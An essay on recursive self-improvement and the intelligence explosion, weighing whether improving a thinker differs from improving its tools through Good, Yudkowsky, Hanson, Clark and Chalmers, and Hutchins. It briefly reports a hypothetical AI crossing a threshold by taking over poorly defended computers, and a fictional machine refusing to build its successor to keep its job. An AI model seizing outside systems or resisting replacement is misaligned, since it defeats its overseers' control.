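# Is improving the optimizer different in principle from improving its tools?

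## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the distinction it needs

An intelligence explosion is a predicted runaway growth in machine capability. Once an AI system can design AI systems better than people can, each generation is predicted to design a better successor, so that capability grows ever faster until it far exceeds human ability. Researchers call the underlying process recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements also increase its ability to improve further. The idea dates from the early years of computing, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued over it ever since.

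Defenders of the argument see an AI that redesigns itself as something new, different in kind from people who build better tools. Critics answer that the line between a thinker and its tools depends on what one counts as part of the thinking system, and that people, instruments and institutions have been improving one another for thousands of years.

### Good's argument

The classic statement of the argument is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concludes that the first such machine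 is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first step of Good's argument follows from his definition. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can build, and by definition it designs better than people do, then it can design something better than itself. Going further takes an extra premise, that each new machine is also better than the last at designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates Good's argument as each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn. In a reply, the philosopher Prinz (2012) describes the reasoning as a simple induction from intelligence of degree n to degree n+1. Chalmers supplies the premise that Good never states, calling it the proportionality thesis, which is the claim that increases in intelligence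 always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Good did answer some smaller objections. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, "by acquiring new equipment". Another objection was that there is no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since people can already produce human brains by having children. He replied that for perhaps double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent. His dates were wrong. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and in the 1965 paper he put the odds of one being built in the twentieth century at better than even. These errors count against his forecasting, but not against his conditional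 claim that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion.

### The rejoinder from tools

People have used tools to make better tools for millennia without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture published a few years earlier, Good (1959) granted that people had for over 2,000 years been devising tools that aid thought or partly replace it. His examples were Aristotle's logic, Boole's laws of thought, the theory of probability, the calculating machines of Pascal and Leibniz, and the bigger one that Charles Babbage never finished.

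The rejoinder poses a difficulty for Good's argument because it has the same form. Tools help make better tools. A better lathe cuts the parts for a better one, which cuts the parts for a better one still. Yet this process has never led to runaway improvement in lathes, so the form of the argument is not enough by itself to establish an explosion. The AI researcher François Chollet built much of a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion on a similar rejoinder, with science and civilization in place of the lathe.

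Defenders usually reply that a lathe doesn't decide what to make. In this argument, an *optimizer* is a process that searches among possible designs or actions and picks better ones, such as a brain, natural selection, a research group or an AI. A *tool* is something an optimizer uses to get results, and it does not itself choose what to try next. On this view, centuries of progress in lathes and logic changed only the tools, while the human brain that chose what to try next stayed much the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, where he calls the brain a "protected interpreter". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws a similar line in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). Programmers build ever better AI software with ever better software tools, but because the programmers "remain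 unenhanced", he does not call this self-improvement, or at most calls it an indirect kind.

Good also relied on this distinction between better thinkers and better tools, without arguing for it. In the 1962 essay he considers the chance that machine intelligence has a ceiling, so that people get only "fantastically useful" machines for retrieving information. He expects even these to transform scientific research, but not to cause an explosion. The main hope for an explosion, he writes, would then be "specially bred men and women".

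If the distinction is sound, the long history of tool-making is no counterexample to Good, since the part his argument concerns never changed. If it is unsound, a defender has to argue instead that the feedback loop through AI yields larger gains, or runs faster, than the loop through lathes. That may well be true, but it is a claim about quantities that have to be measured and can't be derived from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

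### A researcher, a notebook, a compiler and a model

Suppose a researcher at a laboratory that builds AI models keeps a notebook of past experiments. An AI model writes most of her code, and a compiler translates it into instructions a processor can run so that she can test it. Over a year, she moves to a searchable notebook, the compiler becomes faster, she takes advanced training, and the laboratory replaces the model with a stronger one. Which of these four changes improved the optimizer?

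The answer depends on the *system boundary*, the choice of what counts as inside the system and what counts as its environment.

| Improvement | Boundary around the researcher | Boundary around the AI model | Boundary around the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better notebook | No, a better tool | No | Yes |
| Faster compiler | No, a better tool | No, a better tool | Yes |
| Better-trained researcher | Yes | No, a better-informed user | Yes |
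| Better model | No, a better tool | Yes, if the successor is the same system | Yes |

If the optimizer's boundary is around the researcher, she does the searching and everything else serves her, so only her training counts as improving the optimizer. If the boundary is around the laboratory, the whole organization does the searching, by trying designs for the next model and keeping the good ones. A faster compiler lets it run more experiments a week, and a searchable notebook stops it from repeating last spring's failures. All four changes happen inside the laboratory and make it better at finding designs.

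Whether work is object-level or meta-level depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The *object level* is work on a problem, and the *meta-level* is work on whatever does the problem-solving. Good made a similar distinction in the 1959 lecture. He proposed that an "organization" with an aim and a procedure for reaching it learns if it changes the procedure in the light of experience so as to tend to improve it. The method for changing the procedure is a "procedure of type II", which can itself improve by learning of type II, and so on. This definition fits a brain and a laboratory equally well. When the researcher tunes the compiler, the work is object-level if she is the system, because her own way of thinking stays the same. If the laboratory is the system, the same work is meta-level, because the compiler is part of how the laboratory solves problems.

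The definition of a tool doesn't settle things either. If she asks the model for a faster way to load data, and it writes six versions, times them and keeps the quickest, it has searched among designs and picked a better one. That makes it an optimizer, though she is using it as a tool. A modern compiler does something similar on a small scale when it compares sequences of instructions and keeps the most efficient. Only the notebook is purely a tool. Even the researcher's training, which looked like the safe case, becomes ambiguous if the course mostly taught her how to instruct the model. Most of her new skill would be worthless without the model, so it is unclear whether the optimizer improved or only its use of the tool.

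Good ran into this himself. His 1962 essay says that if many machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. One could say the same of the researcher and her model. In the 1965 paper, the ultraintelligent machine has a large conventional computer "at its beck and call", which places that computer outside the machine. Yet the machine that won't design its own replacement improves itself by acquiring equipment, which places the equipment inside. Yampolskiy would reject the second case. He argues that buying more memory of a type the system already uses makes it faster without making it better at improving, whereas engineering a faster type of memory would count.

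He also questions the word "self", asking what has improved if most of the code changes from one generation to the next. He suggests dropping the word and speaking of a system creating a different system that is better at the same goals. This describes the laboratory's model almost literally, because the laboratory replaced last year's model with this year's. Anyone who says that the model improved itself has already widened the boundary of the system to include a series of models and whatever produces them.

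### What would make the line principled

Many useful distinctions have unclear borderline cases, so none of this shows that the distinction between improving an optimizer and improving its tools is meaningless. It would be more than a habit of description if it passed three tests.

The first is that different observers, given the same facts, should draw the line in the same place. If a psychologist counts one improved optimizer in the table above and the laboratory's director counts four, and neither has any fact wrong, then where they draw the line depends on what interests each of them. Agreement alone proves little, however. Everyone can agree on where the laboratory's property ends, but that boundary doesn't mark a change in the kind of progress being made in AI.

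So the line should also mark a difference in how the process behaves over time. A better notebook might save an hour a day this year and the same hour next year, while a better optimizer should change the pace at which later improvements arrive. A system that works on itself need not do this, so working on itself isn't sufficient for an explosion. Yampolskiy's counterexample is a compiler that makes programs faster and is run on its own code. To take illustrative figures, the first pass might speed it up by 20 percent and the second by 3 percent, and after a few more passes there is no further gain.

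Finally, the difference in behavior has to be the one the explosion argument relies on, a gain in the ability to make further gains. The line between living and non-living things does well on the other two tests, since observers mostly agree about it and living things do behave differently over time by growing and breeding. But improving a potato doesn't make it able to improve potatoes further. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad finds a subtler mistake of this kind in Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed to the small gap between Alan Turing and an average person and the large gap between what each could design. Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design computing machines. That seems right, and it means the line shouldn't be drawn around intelligence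 if the argument depends on design ability. Likewise, the laboratory's model may get much better at French verse without speeding up work on the next model.

### Four conclusions in one

People who speak of an intelligence explosion usually mean four things at once: growth accelerates, the change is abrupt, the gains stay inside one project, and people are no longer needed. Each can be true without the others, and the distinction between improving the optimizer and improving its tools affects each differently.

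The argument for an intelligence explosion centers on acceleration. Thorstad points out that the word is ambiguous, since a quantity that doubles every year speeds up in absolute terms while its percentage growth stays constant. Good's induction doesn't establish even constant percentage growth, because its step from n to n+1 holds in all three of the following cases. In the first, each machine takes a year to design a successor 10 percent more capable, so capability grows by 10 percent a year and a thousandfold gain takes about 73 years. In the second, the gains stay at 10 percent but design time shrinks in proportion as capability rises, so the first design takes a year, the next 1/1.1 of a year, and so on. The times add up to 1/(1 − 1/1.1) = 11 years, and infinitely many generations fit within that period. In the third, the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on.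 Every machine still designs a better one, but capability never gets 22 percent above where it began.

Acceleration also doesn't have to last. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. The distinction between thinker and tool may matter least for this first conclusion, because any loop with strong enough returns accelerates, whatever its parts are.

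Abruptness is about how quickly the change happens. Growth could accelerate gradually over centuries, and a sudden jump could end in a plateau. In his 1959 lecture, Good expected a jump because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having plenty of excellent ones. But he thought engineers could lengthen the transition by first simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers, which would give people time to adapt. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

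Good's premises don't include what economists and forecasters call locality, the claim that the gains stay in one project. He thought it *desirable* to have a single machine eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would decide to join up. A prediction of locality needs some reason why improvements made in one laboratory don't spread to others through publications, products and departing staff. The boundary drawn around the improving system matters a good deal here, because a company might keep the gains if the system is a model on its own servers, but no single project owns the wider web of researchers, chip makers and shared methods.

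Good wrote in 1959 that it would "no longer be necessary for people to work", but in 1962 he described human scientists taking "a back seat" and robots still taking orders from humans. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought Good hadn't followed this through, since such a machine would not be humankind's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Of the four conclusions, the one about people depends most on the definition of a tool, because people leave the process only when something else chooses what to try next. Until then, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in close partnership, a relationship he wanted to call "biomechanical". Such a partnership could in principle accelerate for years with the researcher still involved.

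## The case that rewriting the thinker is different in kind

The fullest argument for the distinction that Good took for granted comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would at some point go from modest ability to far beyond human ability within weeks or hours, an event he called "FOOM". Most critics doubted that it would happen so fast, while Hanson mainly doubted that it would be confined to a single AI project. Many people also objected that humanity was already improving itself through its tools.

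### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divides any process of improvement into an improver and a content base, the material that the improver works on. In a *weakly self-improving* process, gains in the content base lead to further gains, while the improver stays about as capable as it was. Human culture, for example, has grown faster and faster because new knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains acquiring it have stayed essentially the same. Similarly, in hominid evolution, each adaptation for language or intelligence opened the way to more of them, but natural selection itself did not improve. In a *strongly self-improving* process, gains in the content base also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky knew of no such process in nature, but he thought that an AI able to understand and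 change its own code could improve itself in this way.

Eric Baum, who wrote *What is Thought?*, saw no real distinction between rewriting the thinker and improving its tools. He suggested that a mind's top level might be a small, fixed piece of code, like an auctioneer who only compares bids and picks the highest. Better modules underneath could then make the mind as intelligent as any change to the top level would. He argued that people had added such modules through culture, and that inventions like the axiomatic method had improved thought itself.

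In *Re*, a mailing-list reply to Baum, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that it didn't matter which part of an AI was on top, because all its intelligence could go into improving itself. As for culture, he challenged people to think their neurons into running at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz. Culture teaches people to pull levers on a machine they didn't build and can't alter. "The further down you reach, the more power," he wrote. This does show that education can't change some things. But Baum's auctioneer stays fixed without limiting the rest of the system, so a system can have an unchanging part and still have plenty of room to improve.

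This unchanging improver is what Yudkowsky called the "protected interpreter" in 2008, or more generally a *protected level*. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and a protected one can't be changed by the programs it runs. He allowed that the improver had sometimes changed. Evolution produced cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, which changed how evolution works, and people developed writing and science, which changed how people think. He considered these changes powerful but rare, and their effect on the brain shallow. For example, the first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, did not start reasoning by it as a result.

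An AI that could rewrite itself completely would still run on something it couldn't change, at first its machine code and ultimately the laws of physics. Yudkowsky argues that neither of these chooses among designs, so everything that does the choosing would be open to revision.

The exceptions weaken his case somewhat. If sex and science changed the improver even a little, history already contains partial cases of strong self-improvement. An AI might be able to change vastly more of the improver than they did, but that would be a difference of degree.

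### Five levels

In his essay "Recursive Self-Improvement" of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky divided the process more finely. He traced the design of a bridge back to natural selection, which built the brain. People then invented science, scientists used it to understand gravity, and an engineer uses that understanding to design a bridge that stays up. Yudkowsky sorted this chain into five levels.

| Level | What it covers | In people | In an AI that can redesign itself |
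|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Whatever builds the mind | Natural selection | Human programmers, and later the AI itself |
| Cognitive | The mind's basic algorithms | Neural circuitry | Algorithms, such as the one that stores its memories |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out | Science, mathematics | Methods for solving programming problems |
| Knowledge | Facts and theories | How gravity works | How chess works |
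| Object | Particular problems | Building a bridge | Writing a chess program |

He admits that the boundaries between levels are "semi-arbitrary", and that in an AI the line between algorithms and knowledge is blurred in theory, though often clear in practice. The order of the levels is less arbitrary. A few days earlier he had described them as a causal tree, in which changes near the root have larger effects because they cascade downward. Even if one merged knowledge with metaknowledge, or split each into ten levels, natural selection would still have produced brains, and brains would still have produced science.

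Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate the cognitive level because they can't observe it in themselves. Someone can remember a birthday party but can't watch the hippocampus store the memory. He suggests comparing people with chimpanzees, who gain nothing from the advice to test their ideas by experiment, to see what the circuitry contributes. He also points to early AI programs that held many hand-written facts but, in his view, never became intelligent because they lacked the algorithms that make facts useful. These examples are good evidence that science needs something like a human brain, but weaker evidence about what a brain twice as good would do, since something can be essential even if having more of it makes little difference.

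### The memory algorithm

The essay's central example starts with a request for a chess program. A human programmer would write it using knowledge of chess, methods for solving programming problems, and neural circuitry designed by natural selection. A sufficiently advanced AI could write it in the same way, except that human programmers, not natural selection, would have designed the system it thinks with.

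Now suppose the AI is asked for a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories. This is in one sense another object-level problem, but X is also the algorithm the AI uses for its own memory. If it finds a better one, which Yudkowsky calls X+1, the AI can install X+1 and use its improved memory on every later problem, including that of improving itself further. In his terms, the metacognitive level has collapsed into the object level. A human psychologist who discovered a better way to store memories couldn't install it in her own brain.

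In a comment on the essay, Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked what "better" meant, since an algorithm might store memories better but retrieve them worse, or give better answers more slowly. He also asked whether the example led to a cycle of self-improvement, or whether it might be more like a compiler that speeds up its own database lookups without becoming any smarter.

Yudkowsky answered the question about measurement by arguing that a reasonably sophisticated AI would have beliefs about what its memory was for and how much its other work depended on that memory. An AI without that insight, he argued, would need human programmers to do most of the improving. This is a fair reply as far as it goes, but Finney's doubt about the cycle was more serious. Replacing X with X+1 shows that the AI can reach its own cognitive level, but not that it is now better at finding X+2.

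### Interest spent and interest reinvested

Yudkowsky explains the mathematics of that further step with bonds. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. His income rises to $100,500 a year and stays there. If he instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, his holding and his yearly interest both grow by 4 percent a year and double in about 18 years.

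Without reinvestment, the investor's total depends only on how much time has passed, which Yudkowsky writes as y = f(t). If the bonds pay m dollars a year, the total is y = m·t, a straight line. With reinvestment, the growth rate dy/dt depends on how much he has already accumulated, so the equation becomes dy/dt = f(y). With the same f, dy/dt = m·y, and the solution is the compound-interest curve y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky uses "recursion" to mean this change from y = f(t) to dy/dt = f(y).

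The same change has a larger effect on a process that is already exponential. If y = e^t, the new equation is dy/dt = e^y, and its solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at the finite time C. Yudkowsky illustrates this with computer chips that double in speed every 18 months. If the engineers who design them were software running on those same chips, the first doubling would take 18 months and the second only 9, because the engineers would then think twice as fast. Each doubling would take half as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into 36 months. He didn't think this would happen, since physical limits would intervene and a faster mind isn't the same as a better one.

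The story also supplies a test that doesn't depend on the equations. A process feeds back on itself if giving it extra output changes its rate. An unexpected $10,000 raises the future income of someone who habitually invests half of any windfall, but not of someone who spends everything. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had been given computers from 2018, the next doubling would have taken 17 months instead of 18, and that with computers from 1998 it would have taken 19. Engineers who were themselves software, running on chips six doublings ahead, would work 64 times as fast. He didn't work at Intel and was only guessing, but anyone with the right data could check his guesses. When Hanson pressed him on the definition of recursion, he said it was a difference between two versions of a system, not a property of a single system.

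### A compiler and EURISKO

Yudkowsky, like Yampolskiy after him, used a compiler run on its own code to show that a program can work on itself and soon stop improving. Suppose the compiler takes 100 seconds to compile itself, and its optimizations make any program run 1.5 times as fast. The first run produces a faster copy of the compiler, which can compile the same source code in about 67 seconds. An optimizing compiler must preserve what a program does, so the faster copy applies the same optimizations as the original and produces a compiler identical to itself. Every later run therefore also takes about 67 seconds.

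Yudkowsky raised an objection to his own example. A compiler might have more possible optimizations than it has time to try, so a faster copy would find more of them. Suppose the first round makes it 20 percent faster, and each later round adds a fifth of what the round before it added. The total gain goes from 20 to 24 to 24.8 percent and never passes 25, so the 100-second run never gets below 80 seconds.

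Yudkowsky describes such loops with a number k, borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another. For the compiler, k is 0.2. If it were 0.9, the gains would add up to 200 percent before running out, and at 1 or above they would never run out. Small differences near 1 matter a lot. When the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have died away. Yudkowsky warned that the analogy with AI is inexact, because a reactor repeats the same reaction, but a program has to find a new improvement each time.

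EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the 1980s, went much further than a compiler. It worked by heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Some of its heuristics proposed new heuristics and could be applied to themselves, so that "investigate extreme cases" was replaced by a rule to investigate cases close to extremes. Lenat used it to design electronic circuits and fleets for the war game Traveller, where it became champion without having played a human before. Yudkowsky noted in 2002 that Lenat's results were controversial and possibly somewhat exaggerated. In 2008 he still considered EURISKO more recursive, in an important sense, than either human beings or natural selection.

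EURISKO still stalled. Lenat helped by pruning its heuristics, but eventually he couldn't get it to improve further. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had his own theory of why EURISKO stalled, which led him to move on to Cyc, an enormous hand-built store of everyday knowledge. If Lenat was right, a program that could rewrite its own rules for making rules stalled because it didn't know enough about the world.

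### Flatline or explosion

Yudkowsky concluded that recursion should lead either to almost no progress or to an explosion, with little chance of anything in between. The compiler and EURISKO are examples of the first outcome. For the second, he relied on history. Natural selection, a crude optimizer working at a roughly constant rate, produced better and better brains without slowing down. The step from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and a human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of the same size. Human brains, also roughly constant, then produced knowledge at a pace he called exponential or somewhat faster. If that knowledge could be used to improve the mind producing it, progress that was already accelerating should accelerate much more sharply. Only a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right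 strength could keep progress at a pace people would find normal, a condition he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

He allowed one exception, that deliberate design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution hadn't. The next day he argued that it would be a strange coincidence if the easy improvements ran out at or below the human level. That is reasonable, but it only rules out a ceiling near the human level. It provides little evidence about how quickly an AI could move through the range above it.

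The equations also allow more outcomes than Yudkowsky suggests. Suppose dy/dt = y^p, where p measures how strongly accumulated gains speed up further ones. If p is 1, growth is exponential, and if p is above 1, y becomes infinite in finite time. If p is one half and y starts at 1, the first doubling takes 0.83 units of time and each later doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the one before. For every p below 1, growth never stops but the doublings keep getting slower. Only p = 1 gives steady exponential growth, but a wide range of values gives neither a flatline nor an explosion. The recursive version of a process with sublinear returns can also grow faster than the original, although Yudkowsky told Hanson it would be slower. For example, the recursive version of y = √t grows as t²/4, which overtakes √t after about 2.5 units of time.

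He can answer this because he defined FOOM as progress that is very fast relative to human society. Even slowing growth would leave people far behind if the unit of time in the example were an hour, but it would look flat to them if the unit were a century. So the outcome depends on constants that his equations don't contain. He doubted that anyone could solve such equations to describe a real self-improving AI, and said he would stick to qualitative predictions.

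Phil Goetz, another commenter, called the claim that progress would flatline or explode the most important and controversial one in the essay. He found it convincing only if the process had no negative feedback, meaning that growth never caused anything that slowed it. Yudkowsky asked him for an example other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. Yudkowsky then suggested bureaucracies, which expand when times are good and slow down the economy that supports them. He said an AI wouldn't have this problem, because the problem comes from human stupidity and conflicting incentives.

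Goetz replied that diminishing returns were real and powerful. He had already argued that anyone who keeps working on the same thing, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, needs exponentially more resources to keep up a constant rate of progress. He added that societies become more complex until they reach the limit of what they can manage, so their problems grow along with their abilities. He wanted to see equations with specific numbers before he would believe that FOOM was almost inevitable. A third commenter, Michael Vassar, disputed the chip example, answering that the number of features on a chip had grown faster than the resources that went into making it. But Goetz was right that the argument needed numbers, because whether a self-improvement loop stalls or accelerates depends on its returns, and nobody in the discussion had measured them for an AI working on itself.

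### Depth and coupling

Yudkowsky's case combines two criteria. *Depth* is the level a change reaches, and *coupling* is whether gains produce further gains. He treats an AI that rewrites itself as meeting both, but many of his own examples meet only one.

| Case | How deep does the change go? | Do gains keep producing gains? |
|---|---|---|
| Bond interest that the owner spends | Not at all | No |
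| Compiler run on its own source | Its own code, but not its algorithms | No, there is a single gain |
| EURISKO | Its rules for making rules | For a while |
| Human knowledge | Mostly knowledge and metaknowledge | Yes |
| Engineers running on their own chips (imagined) | The speed of thought, but not its quality | Yes, up to the physical limits |
| AI that rewrites its cognitive algorithms | The cognitive level | This is the point in dispute |

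EURISKO shows that making changes at a deeper level doesn't guarantee lasting growth. The compiler is a more debatable example, since in 2002 Yudkowsky held that an optimizing compiler's gains "are not self-improvements" because the program's design stays the same. But that position fits poorly with his reply to Baum, where he also used a gain in speed to illustrate the power of deeper changes. A brain running at 200 megahertz would be a million times faster, a much bigger gain than the compiler's, but it would still be a single gain unless the faster brain went on to find others.

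Lasting growth doesn't require depth either. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky says that knowledge fed on knowledge with k above 1 while human cognitive algorithms stayed roughly constant. In a postscript, he partly retracts the claim that knowledge grew exponentially, but not that it fed on itself.

Pearson, a commenter on the essay, doubted that the brain had been constant, because adults grow new cells in the hippocampus, people born blind who read braille devote more of the brain to their fingers, and all learning is in some sense rewiring. Yudkowsky replied that he meant constant rules for adapting, not constant connections between neurons. Pearson answered that nobody knew how deep the adaptation went, or whether there were any constant rules underneath. Human history is a case of deeper change than Yudkowsky allowed if Pearson was right, and of compounding without deep change if Yudkowsky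 was. Either way, it is an awkward precedent for the claim that an AI would be the first system to have both compounding and deep change.

Depth could still matter a great deal inside a coupled process. Suppose knowledge K grows at the rate dK/dt = B·K, where B is the quality of the brains producing it, and that K doubles every ten years when B is 1. A single improvement that raises B to 1.5 would cut the doubling time to 6.7 years, but growth would stay exponential. If B instead doubles whenever K does, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as it did for the engineers running on their own chips. So the kind of growth changes only if B keeps rising as K does.

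The equation would be the same if B stood for the number of researchers, or for the computers they use. Yudkowsky accepts that farming, by feeding more people, may have sped up the growth of knowledge. But he thinks better minds are worth far more than extra ones, and points out that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, even though their combined brains are about as large as ours. He may well be right, but this is a claim about how much each kind of improvement yields.

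He puts the turning point at coupling elsewhere too. His 2002 paper describes four stages of self-improvement. In the first, a program exhausts a fixed set of routines, as a compiler does. In the second, it searches for improvements, but needs exponentially more computing power for each equal step forward. In the third, it always has many small improvements available, but only its human programmers can open up new kinds. In the fourth, its own improvements sometimes open up new kinds. The program works on its own code in all four stages, but its improvements set off further rounds of improvement only in the fourth.

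Likewise, in 2008 he expected the real FOOM only when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. But he also thought that an AI making slow progress might cross the threshold by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet, just as adding uranium makes a pile critical. He described this as an object-level gain that wasn't particularly recursive. So on his account, a change as shallow as adding hardware could turn slow self-improvement into explosive growth.

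Hanson questioned whether depth was the right thing to look at. He said one can describe a new thing as completely new or as another example of something familiar, depending on what one emphasizes, so the issue was which "abstractions are most relevant". Many past innovations had opened something up to deliberate change for the first time, and each had made other growth easier, so he asked why only changes to mental architecture deserved the name "recursive". Yudkowsky replied that an abstraction too coarse to describe the new feedback loop was no basis for extending old trends past the point where the loop begins, and that doing so would be like predicting a bird's flight outside the atmosphere. He also claimed, more modestly, that inventing agriculture and rewriting one's own source code are at least two different things, and that people have to accept this before they can argue about whether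 the two will behave alike.

That modest claim seems right, but it doesn't settle how differently the two would behave. Hanson thought new abstractions should prove themselves on nearby cases, where evidence is plentiful, before anyone applied them to distant ones. Coupling can pass such a test, since anyone can give a process extra output and watch its rate. Depth is harder to test because the clearest case of a large change at the cognitive level, the evolution of human beings, happened only once. Yudkowsky used this case against Hanson, asking how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions that had proved themselves before it existed. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might well have lacked enough evidence to do a decent job.

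## The case that the mind already includes its tools

Tim Tyler, another commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay at the blog Overcoming Bias, argued that augmented humans should be treated as "single cybernetic entities", meaning sensors linked to actuators by a great deal of computing power, some of it in neurons and some in machines. He was answering Yudkowsky's claim that anyone who wanted to see brain circuitry vary would basically have to look at a chimpanzee. Tyler replied that people fill their brains with culture and then add machinery, some far more than others. In his view, someone who studies only the neurons leaves out the part where all the change is taking place, and so concludes that self-improvement hasn't started yet.

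Tyler also argued that brains had been shaping brains for millions of years, because intelligent animals choose their mates. Yudkowsky cited this as an example of silliness. He replied that no cavewoman fell in love with a caveman because she foresaw that his slightly mutated visual cortex would lead to further useful mutations. Without that foresight, mate choice is just another selection pressure. Tyler then narrowed his claim, writing that the past had "intelligent selection" and that the new development would be intelligent design. He also expected a dramatic change when people drop out of the loop and it can run at something like full speed.

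So the two men disagreed less than it seemed. Tyler accepted that something large was coming. His only objection was to the claim that thinking equipment had never before helped to make better thinking equipment. When another commenter asked whether the explosion had begun with cave dwellers improving their tools, he said it had begun earlier, with the first animal brains. That is consistent, but if the explosion has been going on since the first brain, it is little help in predicting the next fifty years.

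Tyler asserted that a person and her machinery form one entity, but he didn't argue for it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had defended a similar claim ten years earlier.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) discusses the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers add an imaginary player whose neural implant rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They argue that rotation by implant is clearly on a par with ordinary mental rotation, and that the button does the same job as the implant. The remaining difference is that the button is outside the skull, and whether that matters is the question in dispute.

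The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that rotating a Tetris shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. They also found that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits. They call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to aid thinking. A purely pragmatic action, such as pouring cement into a hole in a dam, is done for the physical change itself.

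Clark and Chalmers generalize from such cases to what philosophers now call the parity principle. If part of the world does something we would readily count as thinking had it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking. In a later version, quoted by the philosopher Michael Wheeler, Clark added the words "for that time". A borrowed calculator could therefore be part of someone's thinking for just a morning.

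Clark and Chalmers use their best-known example to argue that beliefs, too, can extend beyond the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and walks there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed it too before he opened the notebook. His actions could instead be explained by his beliefs about what the notebook contains, but they think this would add a pointless step, just as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory would.

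Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person can look up as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and automatically accepts what he finds there. Each entry is also there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are less sure about this last condition, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. In 1998 they thought the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. They also thought that in a very interdependent couple, one partner might play the same role for the other as the notebook does for Otto.

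### The crew and its instruments

*Extended cognition*, the view that tools can be literal parts of a mind, still starts from one person. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins instead took a whole team as his unit of study, the sailors who navigate a US Navy ship. Near land, sailors on each side of the bridge sight landmarks through telescopic instruments and report their directions, or bearings, by telephone. Another sailor writes the bearings down, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The lines cross at the ship's position, and the team repeats the process every few minutes. Nobody on the bridge works out the position alone, so Hutchins treats the crew and its instruments together as the thing that navigates.

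This approach is usually called *distributed cognition*. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that extended-mind theorists ask when an outside resource belongs to an individual's cognitive system, while distributed cognition researchers ask how people, artifacts and established practices divide the work.

Hutchins's book describes a ship whose gyrocompass failed on the way into harbor. The navigation team had to correct magnetic readings by hand, doing several sums for each line they drew on the chart. Over a few dozen lines, the sailors settled into a more efficient way of dividing the arithmetic. Hutchins concluded that the team had found this arrangement before any of its members understood it. The team was therefore an optimizer that had improved its own procedure. No sailor had designed the improvement, much as nobody designed the products of natural selection.

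### From a better tool to a better optimizer

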